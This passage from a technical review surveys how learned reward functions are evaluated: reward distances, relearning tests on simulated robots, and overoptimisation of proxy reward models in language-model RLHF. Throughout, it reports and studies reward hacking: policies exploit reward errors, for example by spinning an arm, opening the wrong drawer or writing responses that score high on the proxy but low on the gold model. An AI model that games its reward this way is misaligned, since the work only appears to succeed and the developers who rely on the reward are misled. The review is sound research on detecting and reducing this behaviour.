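In the second experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested how well the distances identify agents. They recorded several agents with different behaviour, computed rewards from their trajectories, and used a classifier to predict which agent each reward came from, based on the nearest labelled rewards. They did this for four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, robot manipulation data and hospital records. SRRD was the most accurate distance in 23 of the 28 cases. Its advantage was statistically significant over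 EPIC in 22 cases and over DARD in 24.

The improvement was usually modest. On average, SRRD classified 3.8 percentage points more rewards correctly than EPIC, and EPIC 2.6 points more than plain correlation. The best case was a simulated drone battle with rewards from one inverse reinforcement learning method, where SRRD classified 78.3% of rewards correctly, EPIC 63.7% and plain correlation 52.5%. On the hospital records, no distance classified more than 64% correctly.

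Neither experiment trains a policy on the rewards and measures its return. They show that SRRD copes better with missing transitions and captures something characteristic of each agent, but not that a reward with a small SRRD distance from the true reward is safe to optimise. A classifier can do well using differences that have no effect on the best policy, and it can also miss a rare fault that an optimiser would find.

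### How far the results carry

Return is an imperfect measure of a reward's accuracy. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward scored −5.04, while those trained on the true reward scored −6.59, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In Bouncing Balls, every other reward produced better policies than the true one. Most of these rewards included shaping toward the goal, which makes learning easier. If a reward at distance zero can give a lower return than one at distance 110, small differences in return are weak evidence of which reward is more accurate. These experiments can show little more than that a distance separates disastrous rewards from decent ones.

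The experiments also include few learned rewards. Those in PointMaze are either good or terrible, and many crude measures could have told the two groups apart. DARD's two main environments add six more, only one of which led to a clear failure. The tasks are small enough for a random policy to explore a good part of them, so broad coverage is far easier to get than it would be for a household robot.

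The experimenters knew the true reward, so they could train the preference and regression networks on millions of time steps with noise-free labels, from the same kinds of rollouts as the test transitions. A reward fitted to a few thousand inconsistent human judgements would probably have larger errors, and in less predictable places.

Most of the evidence comes from people testing their own methods. The later papers include the earlier distances as baselines, which provides some outside scrutiny, but in each paper the new method outperforms them. Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, is also an author of the STARC paper. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not include STARC, so none of these experiments compares all four distances.

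The PointMaze run by Wulfe and colleagues comes closest to a replication, though they could not exactly reproduce the published returns. Their regression reward led to a return of −8.02, whereas Gleave and colleagues had reported −5.47. Plain correlation without canonicalisation gave small distances, 6.59 under random coverage and 32.1 under expert coverage. The learned reward contained little shaping, so EPIC's canonicalisation made little difference in this task.

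The most serious gap concerns faults like Mirage's, where a reward is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in one place that a policy will find during training. The four papers include only one fault of this kind, which the experimenters added by hand, and expert and random coverage both missed it.

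## Simulated control: rewards that pass on held-out data and fail when a new policy is trained

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to fail, but a learned reward can have the same kind of fault unintentionally. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to comparisons and then trained new policies on them. The rewards ordered more than nine in ten held-out pairs correctly, but most of the policies failed.

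### Accurate rewards, useless policies

Tien and colleagues' three main tasks use simulated robots. One is Reacher, the arm task that Wulfe and colleagues also used. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 recordings by true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test set contained all 1,770 pairs from another 60 recordings.

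They then trained two policies in the same way for a million steps, one on the learned reward and one on the true reward. Each cell in the last three columns gives the learned-reward policy's result first, then the true-reward policy's. Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) are additional tasks from the paper's appendix.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
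|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.4 / −6.3 | −747 / 179 | not defined |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | 33% / 86% |

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, arm speed was weakly correlated with reward, and the reward network extrapolated this correlation to speeds far beyond those in the data. In Feeding, the network had learned to reward reducing the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two distances are equal while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most recordings, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

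The held-out pairs were unlikely to reveal either fault, because they came from the same noisy expert as the training pairs. They were also fairly easy. If the 60 test recordings were split evenly among the six noise levels, 85% of the pairs compared different levels, and an expert with little noise is usually easy to tell from one with a lot. Small differences in accuracy were not informative either. In one comparison with noisy labels, a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one trained on less data, which had 98.5% accuracy.

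### Is the optimiser at fault?

When a policy trained on a learned reward fails, the training may be at fault rather than the reward. The usual control is to train the same algorithm on the true reward for the same number of steps. If that run succeeds, the algorithm can solve the task. This doesn't settle why the first policy failed, since a learned reward can rank policies correctly and still give an untrained policy too little guidance.

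Tien and colleagues therefore also scored both policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failed policy scores 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the algorithm did find behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, as intended. In the two-term inequality for regret, the middle bracket is negative, so the loss comes from errors in the reward.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the learned reward scores the failed policy at 191 and the successful one at 816. The reward ranked the two policies correctly, but training failed to find the better one. A developer who looked only at the true return would have rejected a reward that was probably good enough. With only 780 comparisons, however, the HalfCheetah reward was at fault, because it scored the failed policy at 1,608 and the successful one at 1,101.

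### Measuring the shift

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the reward's training data from the new policy's rollouts, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two. In Feeding, hiding the food from the reward model raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of trials. When they trained a policy on the true reward, it succeeded in 99% of trials, even though it couldn't observe the food either.

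The divergence alone is a poor warning of failure, because it measures how new the states are, and a reward can be right about new states. Removing irrelevant inputs from the Feeding reward increased the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0 without making the policy noticeably worse.

They also computed the EPIC distance to the true reward on both sets of transitions:

| Change to the reward model | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on transitions from policy training |
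|---|---|---|
| Noise-free labels → noisy labels | 0.165 → 0.136 | 0.130 → 0.164 |
| Smaller network → larger network | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.598 → 0.707 |
| Food visible → food hidden | 0.165 → 0.684 | 0.309 → 0.699 |

In the first two rows, the change makes the reward more accurate on the training data but less accurate on the transitions that matter for the policy. The differences are small, so they are stronger evidence that the ranking depends on the distribution than that larger networks are worse. The hidden food is a different kind of problem because the reward model lacked information it needed everywhere, so evaluating on either distribution was enough to detect it.

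### Early data and frozen rewards

Researchers had seen rewards fail outside their training data well before 2022. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy and a reward together, collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the rewards captured only part of the task, and policies trained on them did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so they repeated the same volley indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy visiting different states as it learns, and conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

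Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the reward from the best training run on each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward, even though a finished reward ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, which rules out a simple failure to optimise the reward.

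Those rewards were trained on up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout the original agent's training, so a lack of late data can't explain the failures. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that continuing feedback closed loopholes as that agent found them. A new agent can find different loopholes, and no one is giving feedback to correct the reward.

However, continuing feedback doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues added comparisons from the latest policy's rollouts over 50 rounds, updating the reward and the policy each time. The reward's accuracy stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. They were repairing a reward and policy that had already gone wrong, which may be harder than preventing the fault.

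### The relearning test

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues turned the frozen-reward experiment into a standard test. They train the reward alongside a policy, which they call the *sampler* because its rollouts supply the comparisons. They then freeze the reward, train a randomly initialised *relearner* on it, and compare the true returns of the two policies.

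In HalfCheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from one million steps in total to eight million, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. They ran reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five relearners on each reward. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so a developer who chose the reward with the best sampler would have chosen a poor one for training new policies.

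McKinney and colleagues think the mix of comparisons causes this failure. A well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the reward learns little about the difference between bad and mediocre behaviour, and a new policy starts in that range. The Pong result is the opposite case, in which the data came only from the beginning of training and contained too little good behaviour.

The paper doesn't report how the learned reward scores the sampler and the relearner, so it is unclear whether the HalfCheetah relearners exploited an error in the reward or got stuck for lack of guidance. The reward is unfit for training a new policy in either case, but the right repair depends on which one happened.

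A second experiment removes this doubt because it doesn't use a training algorithm for the relearner. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the networks had little training data from the outer room and sometimes gave states there a very high reward by chance. An exact optimiser of the learned reward goes to those states even if the sampler never left the inner room and so never encountered the error.

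Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Networks trained on different samples of the data tend to make different errors in unfamiliar states, so averaging partly cancels a mistakenly high value from one network. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their returns would not have revealed the difference.

In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, training the sampler for longer made the learned reward worse by EPIC distance, but the relearners did just as well. McKinney and colleagues used only synthetic labels and simple true rewards, and they caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

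### Three tests on a policy's own behaviour

"Testing on-policy" can therefore mean several things, and the results can disagree.

| Whose rollouts | What they can expose | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy trained alongside the reward | Joint training never produced the wanted behaviour | Errors in states this policy avoids; dependence on earlier versions of the reward |
| A policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward | Loopholes a new policy finds, and poor guidance from a bad start | Errors that matter only in another environment |
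| A policy trained on the frozen reward in a changed environment | Reliance on features that merely accompanied the goal | Errors that neither environment makes worth exploiting |

The AIRL rewards in the EPIC paper passed the test in the first row and failed the one in the second. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants a policy for the training environment, who can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But the reward has to pass the relearning test if someone plans to reuse it with a different algorithm, a larger network or a new starting point.

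A changed environment can expose flaws in a reward that looks accurate in the original one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a gridworld reward that was fitted to the true reward on an expert's transitions and matched it closely there, but depended on a different rule. In a modified grid, it would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal, and the true return would be zero. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses the same weakness by asking people to give a reason with each comparison, which helps the reward model identify the feature they cared about.

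It's important to retrain the policy after changing the environment, because moving an old policy into the new environment tests the policy as well as the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) discusses the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to collect the coin. Such an agent may ignore a coin placed elsewhere even if its reward was correct.

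### Longer training and unlucky seeds

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applied the relearning test to rewards they had repaired. Their method starts from a faulty hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between a reference policy and the policy trained on the current reward. In simulated traffic control, pandemic planning and insulin dosing, new policies trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

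Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then kept training. The traffic policy performed as well as before and the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. They recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair process used. A pass on the relearning test therefore applies to a particular amount of optimisation.

Whether a reward fails when a new policy is trained may also depend on the random seed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment with frozen rewards in which one seed collapsed while the average across seeds barely changed. In that seed, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable under the true reward. Averaging over seeds can hide such a failure, but a developer who knows roughly what returns are possible could notice that the prediction is impossible, even without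 the true reward.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Some recent evidence from robotics supports using held-out accuracy to evaluate a learned reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to score videos of simulated robot tasks from 1 to 5. They took versions of the model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out videos, and trained policies using its scores as the reward. Accuracy and policy performance correlated at 0.83 across three tasks, and they conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective signal.

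Held-out accuracy is probably good enough to tell a half-trained reward model from a finished one. The comparison covers a wide range of quality, and all but one of the models come from the same kind of fine-tuning, so they may share a fault that accuracy doesn't measure. The optimiser also steered a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, which limited how far the policy could move.

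In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault in learned rewards that both accuracy and rising success can hide. They fine-tuned a simulated robot's policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy with the same algorithm on the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, so the reward caused the difference. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model produced the same pattern.

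Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected easy cases in which the robot achieved very little. Scoring every success above every wrong-drawer attempt would have raised the overall figure only to 93%.

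The fault also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the completion signal and 8.3% for the starting policy. Success rose under both rewards, so anyone who recorded only successes in the optimised policy's rollouts would have missed the problem, even though they were sampling from the right distribution.

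### Can a cheaper test replace retraining?

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects training a policy for every candidate reward because doing so is resource-intensive. Instead, it measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, and argues that this covers all kinds of behaviour, not just that of one policy. The argument assumes a "sufficiently large and diverse" set. Tien and colleagues' recordings ranged from expert to completely random behaviour, but they didn't show what would happen when a policy learned to spin an arm.

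Luo and colleagues offer a more targeted alternative that uses only the starting policy's rollouts. Under a strong KL penalty, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average learned reward is above the average for all rollouts. A developer can therefore sort a few hundred rollouts by outcome, score them, and see which failures training will make more common. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 under Robometer, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32. Both outcomes should then grow at similar rates, and they did, with successes becoming 59% more common and wrong-drawer failures 77% more common.

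The check has to compare a failure with the behaviour it would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes, and the starting policy chose between them by position, so the check compared stacking the wrong cube with stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would encourage the wrong choice in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Across both tasks, the check was right in all nine studies, seven of which they had predicted before training.

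The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it only works if the developer knows which failure to look for and the starting policy produces it often enough to be scored. A sample of this size would probably miss a failure as rare as the earlier 1-in-10,000 example.

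## Language models with a stand-in for the true reward

Experiments with language models have no explicitly written true reward like those in simulated control, and paying people to judge the output of dozens of trained policies is expensive, so researchers use a reward model in place of the true reward. This *gold reward model* labels pairs of responses, other reward models (the *proxies*) are trained on those labels, and policies are trained against the proxies. The gold model then scores the trained policies' responses, which takes only computing time. Researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

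*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these pairs, and the other 10,000 were held out. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

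### The gold score rises and then falls

As optimisation continues, the proxy's score keeps rising. The gold score rises with it at first, then levels off and falls, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. They measure how far the policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and fit the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

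reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In both, α reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × (distance at the peak) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 × the peak distance | 2.7 × the peak distance |

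In practice, these distances correspond to very different amounts of optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with the number of draws. If the gold score peaks at 100 draws, then by this formula the whole gain would be lost at about 5 million draws, which is too many to be practical. In PPO without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700.

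Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has not been tested this way, and it can't hold near the start of training, where its slope approaches infinity.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. Held-out data may therefore be adequate for comparing reward models that differ only in size and amount of training data. When the policy had moved a given distance, the gold score was the same whether a KL penalty or early stopping had limited the movement. Gao and colleagues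 warn that this last result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold score by half as much as the proxy score, but the gold score still never falls. The other kind appears when the policy leaves the range of the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it saw but not of very long ones. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind to cause most of the fall in the gold score. Test responses sampled from the starting policy can measure the noise, but they include few or none of the very long answers that would reveal the second kind of error.

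Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had given for best-of-n.

The original experiments also did not establish how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose linearly with √(log M). On that fit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. The exact form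 is uncertain, because log M fits almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, but both fit far better than a straight line in M.

Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the number of draws can grow roughly in proportion to M. The theory gives every response an independent reward, so, like the coverage bounds, it assumes that the comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. The experiments only select or reweight responses that the starting policy had produced, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. They don't involve training a policy, so they can't show what happens when a policy learns to write new responses.

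### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well this accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting policy, which they optimised with best-of-n and with PPO without a KL penalty. The 2,733 test prompts came from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

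For each pair they computed the share of the possible gain that the policy kept:

(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

They call this the normalised drop ratio and use it as their measure of regret, although a higher value is better. Its Spearman rank correlation with accuracy was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

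Reciprocal rank measures how good a policy a developer gets by picking the most accurate proxy. It is 1 if the resulting policy is the best of the nine, ½ if it is the second best, and so on. The average was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO. A pick that always came second would score 0.5.

The RewardBench responses come from a mixture of models. Wen and colleagues therefore tried test sets in which all the responses came from a single model, including the one they were optimising:

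| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The paper concludes that sampling from the model under optimisation may not be necessary. The table supports this only for the starting policy. The Llama responses came from the model before optimisation, and no test set contained responses from a PPO-trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the optimised policy's own responses would predict better. For PPO, the starting policy's responses gave the highest correlation, but their lead over the original responses (0.038) is smaller than the reported spread (0.047).

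The way Wen and colleagues made the proxies probably also hides the effect of the test distribution. Random label flips add noise to every kind of response, so almost any sample will show which proxy is noisier. The learned rewards in PointMaze similarly had errors over much of the maze, and their ranking hardly depended on coverage. A proxy that overrates one particular kind of answer is more like Mirage, but none of the ten was designed to have this fault.

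### Good responses, more responses and the right prompts

The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues drew many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one for best-of-n, and a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so it matters more how well the proxy distinguishes excellent responses from decent ones.

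This is the best evidence in the study that a test should use the kind of responses that optimisation produces. It also suggests a way to approximate those responses before training, by sampling many from the starting policy and testing on the best. However, Wen and colleagues ranked the responses by *gold* score. A response that exploits the proxy has a high proxy score and a low gold score, so a test that pairs excellent responses with decent ones would leave it out.

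Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO result from 0.642 to 0.671. Replacing accuracy with a measure of agreement over the whole ranking raised it to 0.688. For a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. However, labeling is the main expense, and ranking five responses takes several comparisons. When Wen and colleagues held the number of noisy comparisons constant, extra responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results but made no significant difference for PPO.

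The prompts used to measure accuracy also have to match the task, at least for best-of-n. There, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with the result on mathematics, compared with 0.244 for accuracy on coding prompts. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.145 with the result on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training because they all update the same policy.

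They also checked whether they could detect overoptimisation from accuracy. If a proxy's only error were normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine what share of its apparent gain is real. Half would be real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths at 90%. Some proxies deviated widely from this relation. Best-of-n rarely lowered the gold score when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it lowered the score for nearly every proxy when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, even where the accuracies were similar.

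### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, not how far apart it scores them, but that gap matters when a policy learns from the scores. Suppose the starting policy gives responses A and B half the time each, and response C about once in a billion. Their true rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

| Reward model | Score for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance over the policy's responses |
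|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.005, −0.005, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Inaccurate | 0.5, −0.5, 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.25 |

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO move probability from B to A at a rate proportional to the difference between their scores. A policy therefore learns this preference a hundred times faster from the inaccurate model, which ranks two of the three pairs wrongly. That model's serious fault is that a policy trained on it for long enough will end up giving C. But a developer who stops early will get a better policy from it than from the more accurate model.

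Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The *reward variance* for a prompt is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to it. They prove that raising any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount takes time at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts under the starting policy. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. This second proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response.

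Low variance increases the loss from incomplete training, which is the middle bracket in the account of regret. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

The result also depends on the policy. If a second starting policy produced B and C half the time each, the accurate model in the example would separate them by almost a full point, and the policy would learn quickly. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score, regardless of which policy it will train, can't reflect this.

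Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together. They put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance would not merely reflect different units.

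| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses and −0.507 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940. Training on the squeezed model raised the gold score more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, even training directly on ArmoRM raised it more slowly than training on one of the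 proxies, though the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could later decline.

The negative correlation for the starting policy's responses covers only six reward models and depends heavily on the artificial one, which is perfectly accurate and slow by construction. The other five learned from comparisons, and accuracy on the starting policy's responses ranks them in the same order as variance does, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more for ordinary reward models. Accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks these five in nearly the reverse order, so a developer who relied on it would choose the proxy that wasn't trained on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses, and that these models tended to cause reward hacking.

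This seems to contradict the finding that it hardly matters which model writes the test responses. The likely explanation is that the two groups studied different errors. Wen and colleagues' proxies differed in how noisy their labels were, which affects accuracy on all responses. Razin and colleagues' proxies had learned from different responses, so they were accurate on different responses, and the choice of test responses could reverse their ranking.

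Among four public reward models tested with several starting policies, the best one depended on the policy. One model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not benefit. High variance helps a policy increase the reward it is trained on faster, whether or not that reward is accurate.

### Reward models that follow the policy

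If a reward model fails because the policy has changed, one remedy is to update the reward model too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy task in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny network. The network's accuracy on pairs of actions from the current policy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

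They reuse the old comparisons. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. Retraining on the weighted pairs focuses the reward model on the responses the policy gives now, without any new labels. But the estimation error in their theorem grows with the largest weight, and a pair in which both responses have become 100 times more likely has a weight of 10,000.

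On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, two rounds of retraining the reward model raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by the gold model. The weights' contribution to this gain is doubtful. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 million into 1.02. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy near its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without retraining the reward model. Weights also can't help with kinds of response that appear in none of the comparisons.

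Collecting new comparisons avoids that limit. Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, covering the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would increase the gain by βd·log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total distance.

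*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable. Tien and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to repair a robot policy that had already gone wrong.

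Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones, which suggests that matching the current policy isn't all that matters. Part of the advantage is quantity, since by the fourth round the combined set was four times as large. But a policy that restarts from the beginning also passes through ordinary and mediocre responses again, and the reward model still has to score those correctly. McKinney and colleagues' results with HalfCheetah are consistent with this.

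Some developers update the reward model continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy at Google DeepMind. A separate reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated human choices. Their *offline* method collected all the comparisons from the starting policy. The most successful alternative updated its reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it sampled 16 responses from the current policy and requested a label for the pair on which 100 versions of its reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as the offline method did with 200,000. The predicted thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

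This is strong evidence that the source of the comparisons matters, although some of the saving comes from choosing informative pairs. However, Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods still collapsed after a certain number of batches, even though their labels came from the current policy's responses. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy prevented the collapse. This fix changes the optimiser, so errors in the reward model were probably not the only cause.

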